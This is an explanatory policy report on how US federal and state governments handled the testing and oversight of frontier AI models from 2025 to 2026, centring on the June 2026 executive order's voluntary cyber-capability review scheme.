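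At some point the government and the two companies rewrote the agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a notice of May 2026, says the new versions reflect Lutnick's directions and the administration's AI plan but does not give their terms. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson describing the partnerships as "ongoing". By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

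Government testing continued after January 2025 and, judging by the number of evaluations, appears to have grown, but it covered only developers that agreed to it. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did not sign such agreements until May 2026. When xAI released Grok-3, a model above the 2023 order's threshold, the company no longer had to report to the government and had not announced any agreement to let CAISI test its models.

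### The AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which Trump had ordered in January. It repeated the January complaint about barriers to innovation in sharper terms, writing that the 2023 order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The White House was objecting more to the regulation that might have followed the order than to the test reports themselves.

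The plan's section on testing frontier models warns that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", through cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It argues for testing American models because the United States is ahead, so their dangers are "likely to be a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". On this view, evaluating American models also provides intelligence about rivals, which helps explain why an administration so opposed to AI regulation wanted more evaluation.

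The plan recommended that CAISI evaluate frontier systems for these risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers", with help from agencies that know about weapons and hacking. CAISI and the national security agencies were to keep a set of tests up to date, and agencies were to recruit leading AI researchers to run them. CAISI was also to look for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' models, and study how closely Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points.

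Another recommendation was that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its main AI risk management framework, which had remained in place after the revocation.

The plan imposed no requirements on developers. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2025) put the section on frontier evaluations first among the parts he welcomed. But he added that the plan's value would depend on how agencies and later executive orders carried it out.

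### Conditions on the models that agencies buy

On the day the plan appeared, Trump signed three orders on AI. Executive Orders 14318 and 14320 dealt with data-centre permits and exports, respectively. The third, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. A model must be truthful when a user asks for facts. It must also be neutral, meaning that its developer has not deliberately built partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

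Under the order, a seller can meet the neutrality principle by being open about any ideological judgements in the model, for example by disclosing its evaluations, its specifications or its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). Agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights where practicable. If an agency ends a contract because the model breaks the principles and the seller has not fixed the problem in a reasonable time, the seller pays for taking the model out of service.

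The White House budget office issued the detailed guidance on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. *OMB Releases Guidance on Trump's 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (Kraus, 2025) summarises it. At a minimum, an agency must ask for the seller's acceptable use policy, a way for users to report biased or untruthful answers, and a model card or system card. In these cards, a developer describes a model and usually reports some test results. For some uses, the agency may also request details of safety filters, bias evaluations and changes the developer made to satisfy state or foreign rules. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Models for national security systems are exempt, though the budget office encourages agencies buying them to comply.

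None of this is external evaluation, because the seller chooses and runs the tests. The two principles concern political slant and accuracy, so a model could satisfy both and still be very good at designing a pathogen. But the order established that a federal buyer could make test documents a condition of sale, and a later president could extend that condition to tests for dangerous capabilities.

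### The frontier laws in California and New York

After the federal duty ended, states took up the subject. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect at the start of 2026. It uses the 2023 order's threshold of 10^26 training operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, including how far outside evaluators took part. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

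SB 53 does not require outside testing, but a developer that skips it must disclose that. The law went further on disclosure than the 2023 order, under which developers' reports were confidential.

New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. When the law takes effect in 2027, large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

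### The order against state AI laws

The administration first hoped that Congress would block state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill, the "One Big Beautiful Bill", with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing those laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on 1 July. A second attempt, through the annual defence authorisation act, also failed (SiliconANGLE, *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation*, 2026).

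Trump then acted alone, issuing an order on 11 December 2025, published in the Federal Register (2025). He argued that fifty sets of state rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups, that some states make developers build ideological bias into their models, and that some state laws in effect regulate business in other states. The order directed several agencies to act against state laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy.

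| Task | Who had to do it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court | Attorney General | 10 January 2026 |
| Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | Secretary of Commerce | 11 March 2026 |
| Deny some broadband money to states on that list | Commerce Department | 11 March 2026 |
| Explain when federal law on deceptive practices overrides state laws that alter truthful outputs | Federal Trade Commission | 11 March 2026 |
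| Open a proceeding on a federal reporting and disclosure standard | Federal Communications Commission | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list |

The task force could argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations override it, or that it is otherwise unlawful.

The funding measures gave states a reason to back down before any court had ruled. States on the list would lose money from a federal programme to extend internet access, except the part meant for building networks, as far as federal law allowed. Agencies also had to assess whether they could withhold other discretionary grants from states with conflicting AI laws. A state that already had such a law could keep both the law and its grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law while the grant lasted.

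The order named only one state law, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which has little to do with frontier testing. But Commerce's list had to include any law that might compel developers "to disclose or report information" in violation of the First Amendment. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are both chiefly disclosure laws, so they were obvious candidates, although a court would still have to agree that requiring these disclosures is unconstitutional.

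The order's argument about start-ups applies poorly to these two laws, since their main duties fall on a handful of very large companies. Its complaint about a patchwork of state laws is stronger, because a developer serving the whole country would have different deadlines for reporting an incident to California and New York, and the other 48 states could add their own. Even so, a company that has written a safety framework for one state has done most of the work needed for the next.

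The federal standard could have mattered most for testing. Trump asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, to consider a reporting standard that would override conflicting state laws, eleven months after he had ended an earlier federal reporting duty. The order did not specify what developers would report or whether outside evaluators would have any role. Depending on how demanding it was, the standard might have restored much of what lapsed in January 2025 or replaced California's duties with weaker ones. The FCC's deadline would start running only when the Commerce Department published its list, and the FCC could end its proceeding without adopting a standard.

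Trump also told his advisers to draft a bill for Congress. The bill had to leave in place state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and states' own use of AI. These exemptions did not cover frontier safety laws or restrict the litigation task force, which could still challenge a child safety law it considered unlawful.

### The March 2026 framework

The White House published the advisers' proposals on 20 March 2026 as the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Digital Health Insights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026) counted 27 recommendations in the four-page framework. None is binding on Congress or anyone else.

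The framework opposed state regulation of AI more bluntly than the December order did. It said states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", because development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and security. It also said states should not penalise a developer when someone else uses its model to break the law. States would keep their general laws on fraud and consumer protection, their zoning powers and their rules for their own use of AI. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply specifically to AI developers, so both would probably have been displaced if Congress had adopted this text.

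The framework offered little to replace them. It advised Congress not to create a new federal body to write AI rules. Its one recommendation on frontier models was that national security agencies have enough technical skill to understand what the models can do and plan for the dangers, in consultation with developers. It did not mention the federal reporting standard that Trump had sent to the FCC in December. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, an analysis from a Georgetown University research centre, noted that frontier risks were not a major focus. It suggested that the White House probably wanted Congress to bar the states from regulating development and then leave the subject alone. In that case, voluntary agreements would be the government's main way of learning about a model before its release.

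### Reactions to displacing state law

Technology companies praised the framework for limiting developers' liability under state law and rejecting a new regulator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). In *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, supported a single national standard on economic grounds and argued that it would help the US compete with China. But the industry was divided. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium in June 2025, and the company endorsed SB 53 before it became law.

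State officials of both parties resisted. Forty attorneys general wrote to Congress against the moratorium in May 2025, and 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, did the same in June. In December Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, also a Republican, argued that an executive order cannot override a state's legislation. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump signed his order.

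Republican leaders in Congress promised to work with Democrats on a national law, but Bloomberg Government wrote that a lack of consensus could doom the effort. Republicans also disagreed among themselves. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had helped defeat the moratorium, published her own draft bill two days before the framework came out. It would override state laws only where they conflicted with its protections, and would give AI developers a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. CSET expected the industry to fight that duty hard, and some states to sue if Congress overrode their laws.

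SB 53 remained in force pending action by Congress. *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, advised companies to prepare for state requirements to overlap with possible federal ones for some time.

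## How the June 2026 order came about

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it did not plan to release its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. The model was too good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. It warned that similar abilities would soon spread, possibly to people not committed to using them safely.

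The administration could take this danger seriously without changing its principles. Lutnick had told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks", including cybersecurity, and Anthropic could point to flaws that software makers had since fixed.

### The meeting at the Treasury

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to the Treasury to warn them about Mythos and the models likely to follow it. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) listed the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those summoned. The list came from unnamed sources, but Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, confirmed on Fox News that the meeting took place.

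Hassett also said that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic's announcement mentions talks with US officials about the model's offensive and defensive abilities but presents the restriction as the company's own decision. *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), a Reuters story reprinted by Claims Journal, cites an unnamed source who said the company had briefed senior officials before the launch. Hassett may have been describing an understanding reached in those talks, or taking some credit for a choice Anthropic had already made.

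The government was also fighting Anthropic in court. According to *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, a pair of commentaries by Ferren and Nguyen for the Council on Foreign Relations, the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" in February because it would not lift its restrictions on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon kept using Anthropic's models while it looked for a replacement.

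Officials soon had a say in who could use Mythos. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, cites press reports that the White House stopped Anthropic from giving the model to more companies. The White House paid less attention to OpenAI's plans for GPT-5.5, although OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute had both found that model almost as capable. Kahn calls this a kind of ad hoc licensing. With a written procedure, both companies would at least have known what to expect.

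### New testing agreements

On 5 May, NIST announced that CAISI had signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Like the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, they cover testing before and after release. Developers often supply versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies can take part, and testing can take place in classified settings.

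Görgen (2026) reports in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* that CAISI deleted details of the agreements from its website within days, without giving a reason. The NIST notice is public, so the deletion does not put the agreements themselves in doubt.

### An "FDA for AI"

The day before NIST's announcement, the New York Times reported that the White House was considering a formal review of new models before their release. According to Citizen Digital's summary of the report, *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release*, officials feared the political fallout from a devastating AI-enabled cyberattack and wanted to know whether advanced models could be useful to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. A White House official dismissed talk of an order as "speculation".

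Two days later Hassett confirmed on television that officials were studying one. Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quotes him as saying that future models that might create vulnerabilities should be released only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before a company can sell it, so Hassett's comparison implied preclearance, which the administration had always opposed.

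On the same day, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, wrote on X that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers". Kahn treats this as a rebuke to Hassett. But the sentence quoted in Bloomberg's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won't Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026) mentions neither Hassett nor the FDA, and Bloomberg connects it with both the feud with Anthropic and the screening of models. Compulsory review had supporters, and Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) notes reports that the administration considered it and then dropped it.

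Wiles and Bessent had taken a larger role in AI policy after David Sacks, a venture capitalist, stepped down as Trump's AI and cryptocurrency adviser in March. Sacks still co-chaired the President's council of science advisers, and he accepted that models like Mythos were a real concern. He expected Chinese and other developers to have similar hacking abilities within six months, so he wanted the government to strengthen American systems and leave American companies alone. On his podcast in May, he argued that government approval before release would solve "a problem that didn't really exist", because Anthropic and others were already keeping such models from the public. Anthropic had done so with Mythos, but his argument assumed that every later developer would make the same choice.

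### Which agency would do the testing

The Commerce Department wanted CAISI to keep leading the testing of models, while the intelligence agencies wanted to lead it themselves, according to a Washington Post story that Kahn cites. CAISI had agreements with developers and experience testing their models, but Kahn points out that its experts did not necessarily have access to classified information or the hacking expertise found in parts of the national security agencies. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for the intelligence agencies not to get early access.

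Görgen objects that an intelligence agency works in secret by default, whereas the FDA publishes its evaluations and people can challenge its decisions in court. The NSA could learn exactly what a model can do without the public learning anything about whether it was safe. Some companies seem not to have minded. The Politico report *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) quotes one unnamed source as saying that industry officials had pushed for the intelligence agencies to lead.

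The draft order favoured the NSA, whose director would decide which models counted as covered frontier models. The lead agencies would have to consult several bodies, including NIST, but the text did not mention CAISI.

The draft made the Treasury one of three lead agencies for the frontier-model scheme, alongside the NSA and CISA, and told it to set up the clearinghouse for software flaws. Neither text of the order explains why. An industry source complained to Axios (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026) that the Treasury had no obvious expertise in the subject, which CISA and NIST normally handle. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests that the reason may have been Bessent's personal influence after Mythos. Another possible reason, according to Ferren and Nguyen, is that the Treasury was one of the few places with staff to spare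 after deep cuts to the government's cybersecurity workforce.

### Lobbying over the draft

On 19 May industry officials received an outline of the order. Under that outline, developers could choose to give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 90 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Three unnamed sources told Politico that industry officials had asked for 14 days instead.

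The companies wanted different things. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, publicly supported working with the government on safe release, and Kahn reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic favoured the voluntary scheme. Anthropic's overall lobbying spending rose to $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, from $360,000 a year earlier, according to Görgen.

Some of Trump's supporters wanted a stricter order. Steve Bannon, his former adviser, and more than 60 other conservatives signed an open letter that week asking Trump to have the government test and approve powerful models before release. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a poll on 22 May in which 79% of Republican voters favoured government testing before release and 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. The institute has a stake in that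 result, but Kahn writes that other polls also show that most Republicans fear AI's effect on jobs.

### The cancelled signing

On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order the following afternoon. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein.

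Trump told reporters his reason was that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order, which he did not name. He added, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead.

Accounts of who persuaded Trump come from unnamed sources. In the most detailed, published by Politico, a senior White House official and two other people blamed Sacks. He had taken part in a review of the order that week, and officials thought he supported it. On Wednesday night he began to object that a voluntary review might become mandatory. On Thursday morning he called Trump without telling the staff and argued that companies were already cooperating and that reviews would slow them in the race with China. Sacks did not respond to Politico's request for comment, but the argument matches what he had been saying in public.

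The evidence about Elon Musk, who runs xAI, is weaker. The Washington Post reported that last-minute calls from Musk, Sacks and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had convinced Trump not to sign. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) recounts that Musk called this false. He wrote that he still did not know what was in the order, and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign it. Meta also said that Zuckerberg spoke to Trump afterwards. Axios reported that all three men spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, but did not say when Trump made his decision. Semafor's unnamed sources say Musk and others worked less directly, by appealing to sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. If so, Hassett's own staff included opponents of the review he had promoted. Musk's company had signed a voluntary testing agreement with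 CAISI two weeks earlier, so any objection he had was probably not to government testing itself.

Four sources also told Politico that the delay was partly because several chief executives could not come at such short notice and because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had planned to send more junior people.

Trump's worry about speed had some basis. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the draft, but they accepted that a company taking part would release its model later than one that stayed out, and that 90 days is a real disadvantage in a fast-moving race. They also doubted whether CAISI had enough staff for the work, since companies had recently released six models in three months. But participation was voluntary, and 90 days was the maximum.

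### From the May draft to the signed order

FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026), citing Politico, reported on 29 May that officials were considering rewording the order or removing the disputed provisions to save it. Trump discussed it with Sacks and White House staff on 1 June, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*. He signed it in private the next day. O'Brien (2026) wrote in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that it was not immediately clear how much the order had changed.

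The signed order differed very little from the leaked draft. Gizmodo printed the full draft in *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, and the Federal Register published the signed order.

| Provision | May draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Early access for the government | Up to 90 days before release to other trusted partners | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
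| Commerce Department's place | Lead agencies consult the director of NIST | Lead agencies consult the Secretary of Commerce, through the director of NIST |
| Developers' participation | Voluntary | Same |
| Who decides which models are covered | Director of the NSA, after consulting others | Same |
| Test of cyber capabilities | Classified, ready within 60 days | Same |
| Choice of trusted partners | Developers and government together | Same |
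| Compulsory licensing or preclearance | The section does not authorise it | Same |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury forms it within 30 days | Same |
| Crimes committed with AI | Attorney General gives priority to prosecuting them | Same |

The remaining differences are small wording changes, such as "Federal Government" for "U.S. Government". The draft came from an unnamed source and left the day in May blank, so the version Trump refused to sign may have differed slightly. But the draft matches the signed order so closely that there is little reason to doubt it is genuine.

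An unnamed source told Axios that Sacks had secured the shorter period, the voluntary framework and the restriction to advanced models, and that he and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had pushed for the clause on licensing. All of these except the shorter period were already in the May draft, so they were not added between the cancelled signing and the actual one, though Sacks may have won them in earlier negotiations.

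The cut from 90 days to 30 was about four-fifths of the reduction that industry officials had reportedly requested, which would have brought the period down to 14 days. The period ends when trusted partners receive the model, so the public release date also depends on how long partners have it before release. If a developer used the full period and then gave partners a month, the public would get the model 60 days after the government did, compared with 120 under the draft.

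The new mention of the Secretary of Commerce gave Lutnick a formal place in the consultations, but the Treasury, the NSA and CISA kept the lead. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, considered the shorter period a minor win for the technology industry. In a briefing by the lobbying firm BGR (2026), he pointed out that the government would still define the covered models and help choose who got them early, and that the signed order raised the same fear as the draft, that a voluntary system could become compulsory.

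Like the earlier version, the signed order also left open what the government would do if it found a model dangerous. Sources had pointed out this gap in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (Mitchell, 2026), the day before the planned ceremony.

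## What the June 2026 order sets up

Section 3 of the June 2026 order contains almost all of its provisions on outside testing. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified test of AI models' hacking ability and design a voluntary scheme for developers to submit models. The agencies completed the scheme in August.

### The classified test

Section 3(a) of the order, as published in the Federal Register, requires the three agencies to "develop and maintain" a benchmarking process for models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The process is classified, but the agencies may share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate".

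The order's use of a capability test could signal a move away from the computing thresholds the government used before, according to Cooper, Cease and colleagues in *New AI Executive Order* (2026). Such a test can catch an efficient model that would have stayed below the 2023 order's threshold, but only after the model has been built. The law firm Ropes & Gray adds that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the classified criteria, and that the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria.

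The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director (the President's adviser on cybersecurity), the President's science adviser, the director of CISA, and others in the Defense Department. The phrase could refer to the choice of threshold or to the decision about a particular model. In the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, Rosen and O'Brien read it as the decision about each model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) assumes the director does both. On either reading, the NSA helps set the threshold and then applies it.

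*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), objects that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, has a part in designating covered models, on the grounds that this favours political over technical expertise. The objection is only partly right. The agencies must consult Wiles, through the National Cyber Director, while they build the test and the scheme, but she is not on the list of officials whom the NSA director must consult about a determination.

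### What a developer may do

Section 3(b) gives developers three options. They may ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model. They may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". They may also work with the government to choose those partners, who receive the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The word "other" suggests that the drafters saw the government as the first trusted partner.

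The government's access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and insider risk (the danger that someone with authorised access leaks or steals the model). The requirements must also cover how the government uses the model, but the order does not specify which uses are acceptable or rule out offensive ones. Jen Roberts, one of ten experts whose reactions appear in the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, expects that measuring each new model's offensive limits before release will give the government a significant intelligence advantage and influence how it plans both attacks and defence.

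Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as authority for a licensing system, but the clause does not forbid them to use powers they have under other laws. Cooper and colleagues describe the clause as an explicit prohibition, as does Matt Petit in the Atlantic Council collection, but its wording is narrower. By early July 2026 the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service lists this as a separate approach from the order's voluntary assessments.

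### When the 30 days run

The order's 30-day period for government access comes before a model's release to trusted partners. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives the correct sequence, in which the government receives the model first, then the partners, and the public later, if at all. O'Brien, reporting for AP on the day Trump signed the order, wrongly wrote that the government could vet models for up to a month before their public release. The introduction to the Atlantic Council collection makes the same mistake.

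The order sets no date for a public release. A public release would come at the end of the government's 30 days only if a developer skipped the partner stage, and the order does not address that case.

Thirty days is also a maximum. Section 3(b) sets no minimum, so a developer that gives the government five days is still within its terms.

Claude Mythos Preview shows how far apart a model's release to partners and its release to the public can be. Anthropic gave the model to its partners in April 2026 and had no plans to offer it to the public. Had the order been in force, the government's 30 days would have fallen mostly in March. The public still could not use the model when Trump signed the order. That day, Anthropic announced that it was expanding access from roughly 50 organisations to 200, according to A&O Shearman's *Trump Administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*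 (2026).

### An invented model goes through the process

Suppose a company called Larkfield is developing a model called Tern and decides to use the scheme. The dates are invented, but the steps follow section 3.

| Date in 2026 | What happens | What Larkfield could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Larkfield asks whether Tern is a covered frontier model | Never ask |
| 2 to 20 September | Government testers run the classified benchmark on Tern | Withdraw the model from testing |
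| 21 September | The director of the NSA decides that Tern is covered | Take no further part, since the decision alone creates no duty |
| 1 October | Larkfield gives the government access to Tern for 30 days | Refuse, or give access for ten days from 21 October |
| During October | Larkfield and the government choose a bank, a software company and a power utility as trusted partners | Choose partners alone, or have none |
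| 31 October | The partners receive Tern | Delay, cancel or go straight to a public release |
| 30 November | Larkfield releases Tern to the public | Choose another date, or keep the model private |

In this example, 90 days pass between Larkfield's first question and the public release, but the order limits only the 30 days in October, which apply to a model the NSA has already designated as covered. The order sets no time limit for the testing before designation, so a slow benchmark could delay Larkfield more than the access period does. Larkfield could avoid the delay by leaving the scheme.

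Now suppose the testers discover on 20 October that Tern can take over the control systems of a common type of power station. The order does not specify what they should do next. They could warn Larkfield, ask it to add safeguards, and suggest more utilities as partners, but Larkfield could still release Tern to its partners eleven days later. Even so, the government would know about the danger before most attackers did, and it could start protecting power stations.

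### The rest of the order

Section 2 deals mainly with defence against AI-assisted hacking. It gave the agencies responsible for military and national security systems 30 days to prioritise their cyber defence. CISA had the same deadline to issue binding instructions to civilian agencies and to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". Other provisions call for finding existing grant money for AI tools that detect software flaws, and for expanding the hiring of cybersecurity specialists.

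The order also sets up a clearinghouse for software flaws, in which companies take part voluntarily. Capable models let many organisations search the same software at once, so several may find the same flaw while nobody repairs it. The Treasury must coordinate the searches, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which repairs are most urgent and help distribute them.

Critics of the clearinghouse doubted that finding more flaws would help much. Ferren argued that flaws are often easy to find, but that school districts and water treatment plants struggle to install the fixes. Sara Ann Brackett of the Atlantic Council pointed out that the government's existing National Vulnerability Database already had a very large backlog. She expected a third agency to add to the confusion between CISA and NIST, which had duplicated some of each other's work on the flaws.

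Section 4 tells the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It creates no new crimes.

### What the text leaves open

The order does not give the threshold for a covered frontier model or describe the tasks in the benchmark. Nguyen calls this provision the order's most consequential and the hardest to carry out. A model that seems unremarkable when tested alone may become a powerful hacking tool once someone connects it to other software and lets it work on its own. Dangerous models will go unreviewed if the definition is too narrow, while the few people qualified to test models will spend their time on harmless ones if it is too broad.

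The order also sets no consequences for a bad result, and requires neither a safeguard nor a second test. In the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's response, Theo Bearman asked that the final scheme set clear expectations for how companies would act on findings before passing a model on.

The order also does not require the evaluation results to be published. The German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* expects them to be classified, which would make much of the order's effect depend on developers. In the Atlantic Council collection, Steven Tiell objects that Congress, states and infrastructure operators will have to act on assessments they cannot check. For example, a hospital could receive a warning about a model without learning which of its systems the model had defeated in testing.

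Agencies have to pay for the work from their existing budgets, and some had recently lost many staff. According to the German Marshall Fund, CISA had shrunk from 3,400 employees to 2,200, and CAISI had only 20 to 30 full-time staff. The government reportedly planned to hire about 800 cybersecurity experts through a new programme, the Tech Force, but the Fund did not expect this to make up for the losses.

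The threshold covers only cyber capability. Bearman recommended adding chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, as well as the ability to speed up AI research without human help. CAISI's separate agreements with developers can cover some of these risks. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, a former White House adviser on science policy, warned in the Atlantic Council collection that the two tracks could leave companies unsure which agency to approach about what.

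It is also unclear how the scheme treats a model a company keeps for its own use. Section 3(b) lets a developer ask about any model under development, but the access period leads up to a release. Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wanted the NSA to consider models that companies never intend to release, because companies use their most capable models internally, often long before releasing them.

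Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) notes that a 2015 statute, which gives companies some legal protection when they share information about cyber threats, was due to expire on 30 September 2026, just as the new arrangements were starting. Developers therefore did not know whether freedom of information requests could reveal what they told the government, or whether sharing it might expose them to lawsuits.

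### The two orders compared

| | 2023 order | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data | Cyber capability above a classified threshold |
| Developer's duty | Report training plans, security of the weights and red-team results | None |
| Risks | Biological weapons, hacking, influence on real or virtual events, and self-replication | Hacking |
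| Evaluator | The developer, which reports its own results | The government, if the developer agrees |
| Secrecy | Companies' reports confidential under the Defense Production Act | Benchmark classified, with assessments shared as agencies see fit |
| Sanction | Penalties under the Defense Production Act | None |

The risks in the 2023 column come from the interim reporting rule. The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model was broader.

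The 2023 order set no penalties of its own. According to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, the maximum penalty under the Defense Production Act is a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. The government can also ask a court to enforce the Act. The fine would have been small for a company spending $70 million on a training run, but the risk of prison or a court order was more serious. The Act also protected companies because, according to its text on GovInfo, anyone who wilfully reveals information that the Act keeps confidential faces the same maximum penalty.

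The June 2026 order could produce better evidence about a particular model, because government testers need not rely on the developer's own efforts. Under the 2023 order, the government was more likely to learn that a model existed, because reports were compulsory.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contrasts Trump's cooperation with industry with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". That contrast is fair for reporting duties, but the two administrations were closer on testing. Levi and colleagues see the scheme as a continuation of the voluntary commitments of 2023, now directed at cybersecurity and national security. The AI Safety Institute's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were also voluntary and gave the government access to the companies' models before release.

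### Reactions to the signed order

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called the order an important step, according to O'Brien. TechNet, an association of technology executives, praised its "collaborative, innovation-driven approach". The Business Software Alliance's *BSA Welcomes EO's Structure and Transparency for Frontier AI Security* (2026) supported giving defenders access to frontier models before "bad actors" have them. The alliance's chief executive, Victoria Espinel, also called the process "structured and transparent", although it is built around a classified test. Jason Oxman of the Information Technology Industry Council told CIO Dive that the United States leads when it relies on voluntary frameworks instead of regulation.

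Smaller companies had reason to be more cautious, since they have fewer lawyers and fewer staff with security clearances to handle a classified process. The National Artificial Intelligence Association's *Response to WH Executive Order* (2026) said that "the details will matter" and that any framework must work for companies of all sizes. It also called on Congress to replace conflicting state AI laws with a single federal standard.

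Several policy researchers welcomed the order too. Kit Conklin of the Atlantic Council thought it struck the right balance, at least for now, between competing with China and managing security risks. In *Rapid Reaction* (2026), a set of comments from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), Philip Reiner compared safety checks to the brakes that let a racing car go faster. But Megan Stifel, also at IST, called the order a missed opportunity because it did not change the incentives that lead companies to sell insecure software.

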